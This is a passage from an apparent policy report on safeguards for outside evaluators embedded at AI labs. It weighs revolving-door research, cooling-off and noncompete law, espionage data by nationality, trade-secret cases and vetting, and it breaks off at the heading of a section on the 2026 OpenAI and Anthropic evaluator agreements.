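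None of these studies measured spying. The Gujarat researchers did not ask whether an auditor had passed one factory's methods to another, and a municipal budget contains little that a competitor would pay for. The studies also did not look at sponsors who want damaging findings, because nobody in these settings had an obvious interest in an unfairly harsh report. The case for random assignment as protection against spies still rests on probabilities like those in the earlier example. Better audits and protection against spies can even be conflicting aims. In Italy's small municipalities, the gains came from opening the list to thousands of newcomers, but a lab worried about its secrets would want a short list of people it had vetted thoroughly.

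## What happens when inspectors later join the industry

Some Italian auditors seem to have been gentler with the mayors who chose them because they hoped to be reappointed. A job at the inspected organisation can be worth far more than a second term. Economists use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between inspecting bodies and the industries they inspect, and they disagree about whether it makes inspectors lenient or diligent.

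### Two predictions about a future job

On one view, inspectors who want a job in the industry do favours for the companies that might hire them. On the other, companies want people who are good at the work, so ambitious inspectors check harder to show what they can do. Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, puts the second view into a short model of an analyst deciding how much effort to make. In slightly simplified notation, the analyst maximises

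*U(e) = w + p(e) × G − C(e)*

Here *w* is a fixed salary, *p(e)* is the chance of a better job given effort *e*, *G* is the gain from getting that job, and *C(e)* is the cost of the effort. Suppose a better job is worth an extra $2 million and a week of additional checking raises the chance of getting it by half a percentage point. That week is then worth $10,000 to the analyst.

The same calculation applies to favours. If softening one finding raises an inspector's chance of a job by a full percentage point, it is worth $20,000 to the inspector and takes no effort. The prediction therefore depends on what employers reward, and a larger pay gap strengthens whichever motive the inspector has.

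### Evidence that ambitious inspectors work harder

Kempf studied 245 analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's, who issued 24,406 ratings of securities backed by pools of loans and other assets between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of them later joined a prestigious investment bank. A separate team at Moody's later corrected the ratings, so Kempf could measure accuracy in a way the analysts did not control. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks, according to Kempf's summary of the finished paper (2019).

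The same analysts also became more accurate when their chances of a banking job improved, for instance because banks were recruiting. A one-standard-deviation rise in those chances made ratings 38% to 44% more accurate. This suggests that the link between accuracy and banking jobs isn't only due to able people getting better jobs.

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, showed a similar pattern. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about false accounting. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% higher damages than those who joined a firm at the median,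 and were more likely to have charged the chief executive personally.

The data include only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so they leave out any case where a lawyer did a company a favour by not charging it. An AI evaluator similarly chooses which parts of a lab to examine closely, and a decision not to examine something leaves little trace.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency. Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge, which could tempt them to favour complicated rules. They admit that the test is crude. Banks in trouble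 may need more people who understand regulators, whatever those people did in their old jobs.

### Evidence that they go easy on future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from patent examiners, many of whom leave the US patent office for law firms that file patent applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that eventually hired them. The gap remained after Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for some examiners being more generous and some firms filing better applications.

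Two further results make it less likely that examiners favoured a firm because they admired its work and later applied there for the same reason. Examiners were also 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work, and the favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign that they were of lower quality.

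The patent office assigns applications to these examiners more or less at random within each technical unit, but the favouritism still appeared. Random assignment evidently does not remove the motive to please a future employer.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts behaved similarly, inflating the ratings of firms they were about to join but not those of other firms they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe that effect as modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

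Newer evidence on federal prosecutors also points towards leniency. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, examined 1,053 prosecutors in corporate cases from 2001 to mid-2025. They estimate that a company had a 37% chance of avoiding both a trial and a guilty plea if its prosecutor later went into private practice, compared with 30% otherwise. Prosecutors' offices do not assign cases at random, and Miller and Curry do not claim that ambition caused the difference. But the financial temptation was large, since a prosecutor with ten years' experience earned at most about $190,000, while partners at leading law firms earned between $550,000 and $1.9 million.

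### Why the studies disagree

Kempf's 2017 paper persuasively explains why studies disagree. Those that count a move to any employer in the industry tend to find that inspectors are diligent, while those that look at employers the inspector dealt with directly tend to find favours. Her own data show both patterns, since optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects in general, but optimism about one bank's deals raised the chance of a job at that bank. She therefore prefers a narrow ban on joining companies the analyst recently rated to a broad ban, which would remove more of the reward for accuracy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise favours limits that vary with the agency and the new job.

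If leniency were the only concern, a narrow ban on joining the inspected lab would work for AI inspections. Someone who evaluated Anthropic could not work there for a while, but could still impress Google or OpenAI with careful work. A rule against spying has to cover those competitors too, so it removes the job offers most likely to reward good work.

A competitor might also pay for secrets rather than skill, and none of these studies could distinguish between the two. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years. They read this as a sign that recent inside knowledge is valuable, but it does not show that anyone disclosed confidential information.

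### The cooling-off rules that already exist

The closest official parallel to a bar on joining the host lab is the US rule for bank examiners (12 U.S.C. 1820(k)). It covers only "senior examiners", who have continuing, lead responsibility for a particular bank and routinely deal with its staff. Under the Federal Reserve's version, set out in eCFR's *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), an examiner who held that role for at least two of their last twelve months in the job may not take pay from the bank, or from a company that controls it, for a year after leaving. An examiner who gave up that role eleven months before resigning can therefore join the bank immediately.

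Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Under section 206, an audit firm may not audit a listed American company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers came from the firm and worked on the company's audit in the year before the new audit began. The auditor may still take the job, but the company then has to wait or change auditors.

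The UK and US governments rely on their general rules for officials to cover the staff of their AI testing institutes. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and its employees are subject to section 207 of the federal criminal code.

| Rule | People covered | Restriction and length | Penalty |
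|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k) | Lead examiners of one bank | No pay from that bank or its parent for one year | Up to $250,000, an industry ban of up to five years, or both |
| US auditors, Sarbanes-Oxley section 206 | Audit team members who take a top executive or finance post at the client | The audit firm cannot audit the client if they worked on its audit in the preceding year | Falls on the audit firm, which loses the client and risks SEC action |
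| US federal staff, 18 U.S.C. 207 | Everyone, with stricter terms for senior staff | A permanent bar on representing others to the government in specific matters they handled. Senior staff may not lobby their old agency on anything for one year | Up to one year in prison, or five if wilful, and civil penalties |
| UK civil servants, Business Appointment Rules | The most senior grades, and others whose new job raises listed concerns | They need approval for new jobs for two years in the top grades and usually one year below. The government can impose a wait or other conditions | No fine under the rules, which the government enforces as terms of employment |

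The federal rule does little to protect a lab. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent former officials from exploiting government relationships and inside knowledge for private clients. It mostly restricts whom they may contact, so a tester could leave the US institute and immediately join a competing lab. The stricter one-year bar starts at a salary above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale (excluding regional supplements), so it probably covers few technical staff.

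The British rules address the fear of spying more directly. A more junior official must seek approval if, among other reasons, they have had access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. The rules also let the government judge each case individually, which suits secrets that go out of date at different speeds. But an official who ignores the conditions faces a lawsuit at worst, and the government would have to convince a court that the restriction was reasonable.

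### What a one-year bar changes

On paper, the agencies must enforce the bank examiners' rule by beginning proceedings against violators, according to the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), but none of the studies above isolates the rule's effect. The best evidence about such rules comes from the one-year bar on senior federal staff, because it starts at a precise salary ($172,400 in 2021).

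Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll records covering 22 million federal employees. In 33 agencies, salaries clustered just below the level at which limits on later employment begin. They estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies responded to the rule, giving up about $6,400 a year to avoid the limits. Salaries at the SEC began to cluster only after its exemption ended in 2013. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same behaviour among congressional staff, whose one-year lobbying ban also starts at a set salary.

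SEC lawyers who stayed above the line brought more enforcement actions once the bar applied to them. This suggests that the hope of a private job had been holding them back. That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the SEC's tougher lawyers got the specialist jobs, but both could be true if law firms hire strong litigators and those litigators still avoid bringing a few cases.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects of other policies. Doubling the bar to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), their plain-language account, compares this with making regulators who show leniency twice as likely to get caught, which would cut leniency by half and the supply of recruits by 4.1%. For each percentage point of recruits lost, better detection would remove about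 12 points of leniency and the longer bar about 4. These are estimates, not observed results, and the federal bar is weak because it still lets former officials give advice behind the scenes. Even so, the estimates suggest putting effort into checks of inspectors' work before lengthening the wait.

A cooling-off period also does nothing about bias from inspectors' earlier jobs. SEC staff who came from an accounting firm are less likely to spot errors in accounts that firm audited, according to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. The bias fades over several years, while most cooling-off periods last one or two.

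### How many applicants a restriction drives away

Research on American state politics has directly measured how much limits on later employment deter candidates. By March 2025, 39 states had restricted the later careers of public officials, usually by making them wait before lobbying. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared states that adopted such laws at different times. According to the Cato Institute's summary, the laws cut the number of new candidates per legislative district by 0.12 from an average of 0.91, or about 13%. Sitting legislators also became more likely to seek another term.

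Evidence on whether the laws deterred the best-educated candidates was mixed. The laws deterred moderates more than candidates with strong ideological views, probably because the ideological candidates cared less about money. Findings about legislators may not apply to engineers, but something similar could happen in AI evaluation. The people who still apply may be excellent evaluators, but if more of them took the job because they believe AI is dangerous, a lab that dislikes their findings will find it easier to accuse them of steering the evaluation.

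Regulators already struggle to keep staff when the industry they oversee pays better. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who began work at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who began two decades later. The best educated left soonest. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports their warning that limits on moving to industry could make it harder to attract and keep well-educated staff. Tabakovic and Wollmann give the same warning, although their results are the strongest case for a limit.

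A restriction also weakens the bargaining position of the inspectors who do sign up, because people usually get a raise by showing their employer a better offer, and these inspectors cannot accept one for a year. An evaluation organisation short of money may take advantage of that. Inspectors are also less free to resign in protest if managers soften a report to keep the lab's cooperation. Paying them during the waiting period would ease both problems.

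### What a contract can demand in California

The discussion above applies only if someone can legally restrict inspectors' later employment. This is doubtful for private evaluators in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop anyone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company.

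In the leading case, the auditing firm Arthur Andersen had barred a departing tax manager from serving his recent clients for 18 months after he left. In 2008 the California Supreme Court held that bar void and refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. Section 16600.5, in force since January 2024, extends the protection to contracts signed outside California. Under that section, an employer that includes or tries to enforce a void clause commits a civil violation, and employees can sue for damages and legal fees.

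Whether this protects an inspector whom the lab does not employ depends on who signs the contract:

- If an evaluation organisation puts a non-compete clause in its own staff's employment contracts, both sections apply. METR, which is based in Berkeley, could not rely on such a clause.
- If the lab makes the inspector sign directly, the clause is probably still void, because section 16600 protects "anyone" and not only employees. The penalties in section 16600.5 are written for employers, so it is less clear that the inspector could use them against the lab.
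- If the lab and the organisation agree between themselves that the organisation's staff will not join a competitor, section 16600 may still apply. Since 2024 its text has covered contracts that the restrained person did not sign.

California courts are more tolerant of restrictions that a business accepts on its own conduct. An organisation could probably promise not to sell advice to the host lab's competitors for six months, if this did not harm competition unreasonably, but it could not safely promise to keep former employees from working for them. Embedded evaluators are so new that no settled case law covers them, and the cooling-off terms in OpenAI's 2026 agreements may be hard to enforce against individuals.

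An agreement between labs not to hire one another's former inspectors could be illegal, because American antitrust law prohibits many no-hire agreements between competing employers. For the same reason, labs would need legal advice about a common fund for inspectors during their waiting period.

### Britain and the rest of the United States

English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets. If an inspector had seen plans for a training run, a court might well enforce a six-month bar on joining a direct competitor, but probably not a two-year bar on all AI work. The British government proposed capping non-competes at three months in 2023 but did not legislate, and in late 2025 it published a new paper whose options included banning them completely. An evaluator in London may therefore be easier to bind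 than one in California, at least until the London evaluator moves there.

The United States has no general federal ban on noncompete agreements. The Federal Trade Commission adopted one in 2024, but a court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rules therefore depend on state law, which varies widely. Florida passed a law in 2025 that allows noncompete agreements of up to four years for some well-paid staff.

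California's Section 16600 voids noncompete contracts, but it does not stop a legislature from restricting later employment by law, as Congress did for bank examiners. If AI legislation provides for embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, the same law could set a cooling-off period that applies in California. Until then, labs and evaluators there have to use safeguards other than noncompete contracts.

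### Alternatives to barring the next job

Secrecy agreements are the obvious substitute, and California enforces them. A former inspector may take a job at a competitor but may not use the host lab's trade secrets there. Federal law allows damages for misuse and prison for deliberate theft. The weakness, as described earlier, is that nobody can see an idea passing between colleagues. Judges in some states will block a move if the new job would inevitably draw on the old employer's secrets, but California's courts reject that argument. They have also struck down secrecy clauses so broad that they amounted to a ban on working in the field.

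Paid leave can work while the inspector remains employed. An evaluation organisation could move someone to unrelated work for the last three months of a contract, on full salary and without access to any lab, so that their most sensitive knowledge is less current when they leave. The inspector could still resign early. Paying people to wait before joining the industry is legally safer than penalising those who don't, though perhaps not free of risk. In 1965 the California Supreme Court struck down a clause that cancelled a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor. A fund should therefore offer additional money for waiting and never take back what an inspector has already earned.

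Disclosure rules don't restrict anyone's career. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required credit-rating agencies to report when analysts moved to companies they had helped to rate, and to review the ratings those analysts had given. An evaluation organisation could do the same. If an evaluator joined the host lab within a year, a colleague who had not worked on the assignment would recheck the evaluator's findings and publish any correction. This would discourage favours, because a softened finding might come to light just as the evaluator started the new job, but it would do little to prevent spying.

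Recusal covers the period before an inspector changes jobs. Federal employees must already stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. Under a similar rule, an evaluator in job talks with a lab, as one has already been with Anthropic, would report the talks and stop working on that lab. To protect secrets, the evaluator would also have to lose access to the lab's competitors, which could halt part of the assignment in a team of six.

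The Sarbanes-Oxley approach might suit California too, since it restricts the organisation and leaves the individual free to take the job. If a lab hired one of its evaluators, the evaluator's organisation could not assess that lab for a year. But while big companies can choose from several large audit firms, a lab has only a handful of qualified evaluators. A lab could also get rid of a strict organisation by hiring one of its staff, unless the rule let the organisation stay and assign a new team.

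### Restrictions as a way to silence critics

A lab could use almost any of these commitments against an evaluator who criticises it. The threat of an expensive lawsuit may be enough to quiet someone on a nonprofit's salary, even if the lab would not win in court. OpenAI has used similar pressure on its own staff. In May 2024 journalists revealed that it had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

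Secrecy clauses are the most likely to cause trouble, because a lab can describe almost any embarrassing fact as confidential. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but much of what might worry an evaluator is legal. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but it does not clearly cover employees of outside evaluators. A well-drafted agreement would list the kinds of secrets it covers, such as training methods and release plans, and explicitly exclude safety findings.

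It also matters who can waive a restriction. If the lab can, it may release evaluators who wrote friendly reports and hold the others to the full term, which would restore the motive for leniency that the restriction was meant to remove. In banking, the head of the supervising agency grants waivers case by case and in writing, without the bank having a say, and must certify that the waiver will not affect the integrity of supervision. Private evaluators have no such agency above them, so their agreements would need to give that power to someone whom neither the lab nor the evaluator's employer controls.

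## Who steals secrets, and what nationality predicts

Unlike limits on later jobs, which apply to every inspector, a nationality rule excludes some people before they start, based on a theory about who is likely to spy. The earlier worked example relied on an assumption that a rival's citizens were five times as likely to spy as anyone else. Nobody has records of spying by inspectors that could test this. The closest evidence covers Americans who betrayed their own government, criminal cases sorted by birthplace, and a few thefts at AI companies.

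### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a Defense Department research centre, covers 209 US citizens and draws on press reports, biographies and other open sources. Most had been convicted, but Herbig also included people who defected or died before trial if the evidence against them was clear.

About three-quarters of the 209 were born in the United States, and the other 50 were naturalised citizens. Among the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, the naturalised share was 34%. Naturalised people make up less than a tenth of American citizens, so they are overrepresented. But Herbig counted only citizens, so a rule that admitted only US citizens would have let in all 209.

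Money was the main motive for 37% of the most recent group and divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, for another 35%. In the 1980s, the shares were 63% for money and 18% for divided loyalties. Divided loyalties played some part for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens in the recent group, but only 13 of the 44 people born in the United States. This is the strongest support in her data for worrying about where people come from, but a passport check would have cleared those 13. Kendall Myers, an American-born analyst at the State Department, spied for Cuba with his wife for 30 years because they admired its revolution.

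A Chinese operation in the 2000s shows how a rival can get around a ban on its own citizens. Tai Shen Kuo, a naturalised American from Taiwan, collected defence information from two American officials for a Chinese contact. One of the officials believed it was going to Taiwan. Of the four people who went to prison, only the courier was a Chinese citizen.

### Criminal cases by birthplace

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) also covers foreigners. Nowrasteh directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours immigration. He counted 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, including some still awaiting trial. More than half had broken a law on arms exports, often by sending guns to Mexican drug cartels, so the remaining 670 are more relevant to AI labs.

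| Birthplace | Identified spies | Annual chance of being one | Compared with US-born people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million | – |
| All other countries | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million | 5 times |
| China | 121 | 1 in 614,000 | 42 times |
| Russia | 19 | 1 in 919,000 | 28 times |
| Iran | 60 | 1 in 168,000 | 153 times |

If the figure for China held for inspectors, a nationality rule would look much better than in the worked example. With a ratio of 42 instead of 5, replacing the 20 rival citizens in a group of 100 would cut the expected number of spies by 89%, provided the rival recruited nobody else.

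That ratio is probably far too high for inspectors. It compares people born in China with all native-born Americans, including children, pensioners and others with no access to valuable secrets. Chinese immigrants are much more likely than the average American to work in research and engineering, where people do have such access. A fair comparison would be between engineers of different nationalities at the same company, but neither dataset allows that. Nowrasteh also sorted people by birthplace, so his figure for China includes people who had long been American citizens. However, he added short-term visitors to the foreign-born population, which makes immigrants' rates look lower than they are.

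The absolute risk is small even if the ratio is right. Suppose that someone with access to a lab's secrets is 1,000 times as likely to spy as the table implies (an invented figure, deliberately high). A group of 20 inspectors born in China would then produce about one spy every 31 years. Whether that justifies excluding them depends on how much damage one spy could do, which might be a great deal at a leading AI lab.

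Nowrasteh's data also show that China does not rely only on its own emigrants. Of the 276 people he lists as spying for China, this time including the arms cases, 65 were born in the United States and 99 were not ethnically Chinese. He concludes that the risk does not justify banning immigration from China, but does justify continuing to keep out individuals who appear to be spies.

### Who gets caught

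Both datasets count only people whom the authorities found, and the authorities watch some groups more closely than others. Nowrasteh lists 17 spies born in China for the years 1990 to 2003 and 167 for the following 16 years, but these counts don't show whether China spied more or investigators looked harder. Nowrasteh also notes that prosecutors rarely pursued Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, although the government considered it significant. Amateurs are easier to catch than trained officers, so the datasets also overrepresent the least competent spies.

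Some of the people in such records may have done nothing wrong. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, by the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim, examined cases under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Kim estimated that as many as one in five Asian-American defendants may be innocent, compared with 11% of defendants with Western names. He based this on how often courts did not convict defendants of espionage, which does not prove innocence. He also allows that people of Asian descent may commit some of these crimes more often, so bias need not explain the whole difference in who is charged.

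Anyone designing a nationality rule faces a circular problem, because suspicion of one group leads to more investigations of it, which produce more cases, which then appear to justify the suspicion. The Chinese government does run a large espionage effort, so some of the excess of Chinese-born spies is surely real, but nobody knows how much.

### Secrets taken from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. In 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him, he began taking confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train large AI models. He later founded a company in China and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

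In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that intent or knowledge (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trial evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

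Ding's seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By mid-October he was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the US government had imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

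Ding's case supports a ban on Chinese citizens, since one would have kept him away from Google's secrets. It gives less support to the idea that governments exploit a hold over their own citizens, because on the evidence at trial, Ding was trying to get rich. The difference may not matter much to Google, whose secrets were headed for China either way, but a lab that wants to prevent the next case should look for outside business interests as well as citizenship.

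Other disputes have involved only American companies. In 2020 Anthony Levandowski, a former engineer on Google's self-driving cars, received an 18-month prison sentence for stealing trade secrets as he left for Uber (Rosenblatt 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump pardoned him the following January.

In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff and encouraging them to bring secrets. Xuechen Li, one of the engineers at the centre of the case, is a Chinese national, but the alleged beneficiary was a competitor in San Francisco (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. In June she dismissed it for good, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything or that OpenAI's engineers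 knew he might have. xAI also sued Li separately.

In the June ruling, the judge held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A competitor that hired a former inspector could make the same request. The inspector would still owe the host lab secrecy, but the lab would need more than the request itself to win a case against the competitor.

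Theft for private or domestic gain is about as common in the records as theft for China. Among Nowrasteh's 670 cases, 177 people acted to benefit themselves or someone else in the United States, and 175 acted for China. The count for China may be too high, because he assumed that foreign-born spies were working for their home countries unless he found evidence otherwise. A nationality rule aimed at China does not address the other 177, who include whistleblowers as well as people seeking commercial gain.

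Ding and Levandowski also left evidence because they took files, but an inspector who only repeated what they remembered would probably never appear in such records.

### What broad suspicion cost American science

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a broad campaign to find and prosecute people stealing secrets for China. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or jobs rather than theft. In late 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and found that almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative the next month, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

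The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues analysed a survey that 1,304 Chinese-American researchers answered that winter. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian-American scholars had circulated the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer.

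Scientists' actions are better evidence than their feelings. Xie and colleagues traced researchers of Chinese descent through their publications and found that about 900 left the United States in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021. Two-thirds of the later group went to China. The initiative was one reason, but Chinese universities were also offering better jobs and the pandemic separated many families. The economists Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American PhD programme between 2016 and 2019. That decline began before the initiative, so generally worsening relations must explain part of it.

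No study has measured how much theft the initiative prevented, so its benefits can't be weighed against its harms. A nationality rule for a few dozen inspectors would be much smaller than a national campaign of prosecutions and would not by itself drive thousands of scientists abroad. But labs employ many Chinese researchers whom evaluators need to talk to, and those researchers might be less candid with a team that excluded people like them.

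### How many AI researchers a rule would exclude

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% worldwide had taken their first degree in China. Of those in this group working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. In 2019, those two shares were 27% and 31%.

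Most Chinese researchers in America seem to have stayed despite the political tension. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. But China now also trains many researchers who never leave, so American labs can rely less on attracting Chinese researchers.

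Some of the researchers who studied in China have since become American citizens, so a rule against Chinese citizens would exclude fewer than 38%. Excluding the full 38% would remove 15 of the 40 inspectors in the lottery example and raise a remaining spy's chance of reaching a given lab from 10% to 16%.

### What American law requires and forbids

Export law sometimes requires a lab to consider nationality. Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation or on a screen, counts as an export to that person's country. The lab may therefore need a government licence before it lets a foreign inspector into certain meetings. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum, so a Chinese citizen with a green card has the same access as an American.

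Much of an AI lab's work may fall outside the deemed-export rule. Companies can generally discuss ordinary commercial software with citizens of most countries, including China, without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the controlled list, but the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce that measure. The rule is more likely to matter where a lab does defence work or handles certain chip technology.

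Discrimination law limits how far a lab or an evaluation organisation can go beyond this.

| Law | What it forbids | National-security exception |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Nationality Act, 8 U.S.C. 1324b | Refusing to hire citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status | Applies if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the restriction |
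| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Job discrimination by national origin, at employers with at least 15 staff | Applies if a statute or executive order sets up a security programme and the person has not met its requirements |
| 42 U.S.C. 1981 | Racial discrimination in private contracts, which several courts extend to discrimination against non-citizens | None in the text |

A lab cannot create an exception by declaring its own work sensitive. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint that it had made permanent residents show a foreign passport before they could start work. The company had been trying to comply with export rules, but those rules did not require it to check passports.

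Broad and narrow nationality rules can conflict with different laws. A rule that admits only US citizens excludes refugees and green-card holders whom the immigration statute protects. A ban on the citizens of one country affects fewer people, but they could more easily challenge it as national-origin discrimination. Courts have not decided how these laws apply when a lab turns away another organisation's employee. The evaluation organisation, as the employer, takes a legal risk if it removes someone from a team to satisfy the lab. Congress could settle the matter by writing eligibility rules into a law on embedded evaluators.

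### Dual nationals and former citizens

Someone with two passports can be acceptable under one rule and barred under another. The deemed-export rule for commercial technology is based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the separate regulations on military technology cover every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. An inspector who was born in Iran and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian under the deemed-export rule, but as both Canadian and Iranian under the military regulations. An American citizen with a second passport counts as American under both.

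China does not recognise dual nationality, and Chinese citizens who settle abroad and take another citizenship automatically lose their own. Such a person would pass a passport check even though their parents may still live in Beijing, within reach of Chinese officials. The check would also exclude a Chinese citizen who left as a child and has no family in China. Citizenship is only a crude measure of the risk of coercion, as it is of the risk that an inspector's promises can't be enforced.

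The American government takes roughly this view when it decides who may see classified information. It normally requires US citizenship, but since 2017 its guidelines have stated that a second citizenship does not in itself disqualify anyone. Investigators ask whether the person has hidden the second citizenship or has acted in another country's interest.

### Vetting people one by one

Individual vetting means checking a person's history, finances, foreign ties and conflicts of interest before granting access. It can reveal risks that citizenship does not show. Of the 67 spies in Herbig's most recent group, 39 had business or professional connections abroad, and 19 of those 39 were born in the United States.

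Vetting also misses many spies. Across all three of Herbig's periods, 138 of the 209 spies held a security clearance when they began, so the government had already investigated and approved them. Vetting is not useless, because millions of other people have held clearances without spying, and nobody knows how many spies the process turned away or deterred from applying. But these cases suggest that a single check at the start is not enough. Half of the recent group were 40 or older when they started spying, and 60% volunteered rather than waiting for a recruiter. Debts, grievances and new loyalties can develop after the investigation ends, so anyone relying on vetting has to repeat it.

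Private evaluators can do only part of this. They can check references, ask about outside income and require staff to report job offers or approaches from foreign officials. They cannot search intelligence files, and a government clearance requires an agency sponsor and can take many months. They also have difficulty checking people who have lived in uncooperative countries.

Vetting can also become a nationality rule in effect. If investigators count every relative in China against a candidate, almost every Chinese immigrant will do badly, whatever their own conduct. One protection would be to require a specific reason for each refusal, such as an undisclosed payment or a close relative working for a security service, and to let the candidate respond to it.

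This evidence gives a lab or an inspection body good reason to ask more questions of a candidate with close ties to a rival state, but only weak grounds for refusing everyone with that state's passport. The records show more identified spies among people born in China, but we cannot tell from them how large the difference is between equally qualified people with the same access. The records also regularly include spies whom no nationality ban would have excluded. The case for a ban would be stronger at a lab doing secret military work, where the law may require one anyway.

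Another option, between full access and exclusion, is to limit what a particular inspector sees. Someone whose parents live under a rival government could test a finished model or review safety procedures while a colleague handles the training methods. This would harm the inspection less than excluding the person, and it would give the rival government less reason to pressure the family.

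## The 2026 agreements for evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

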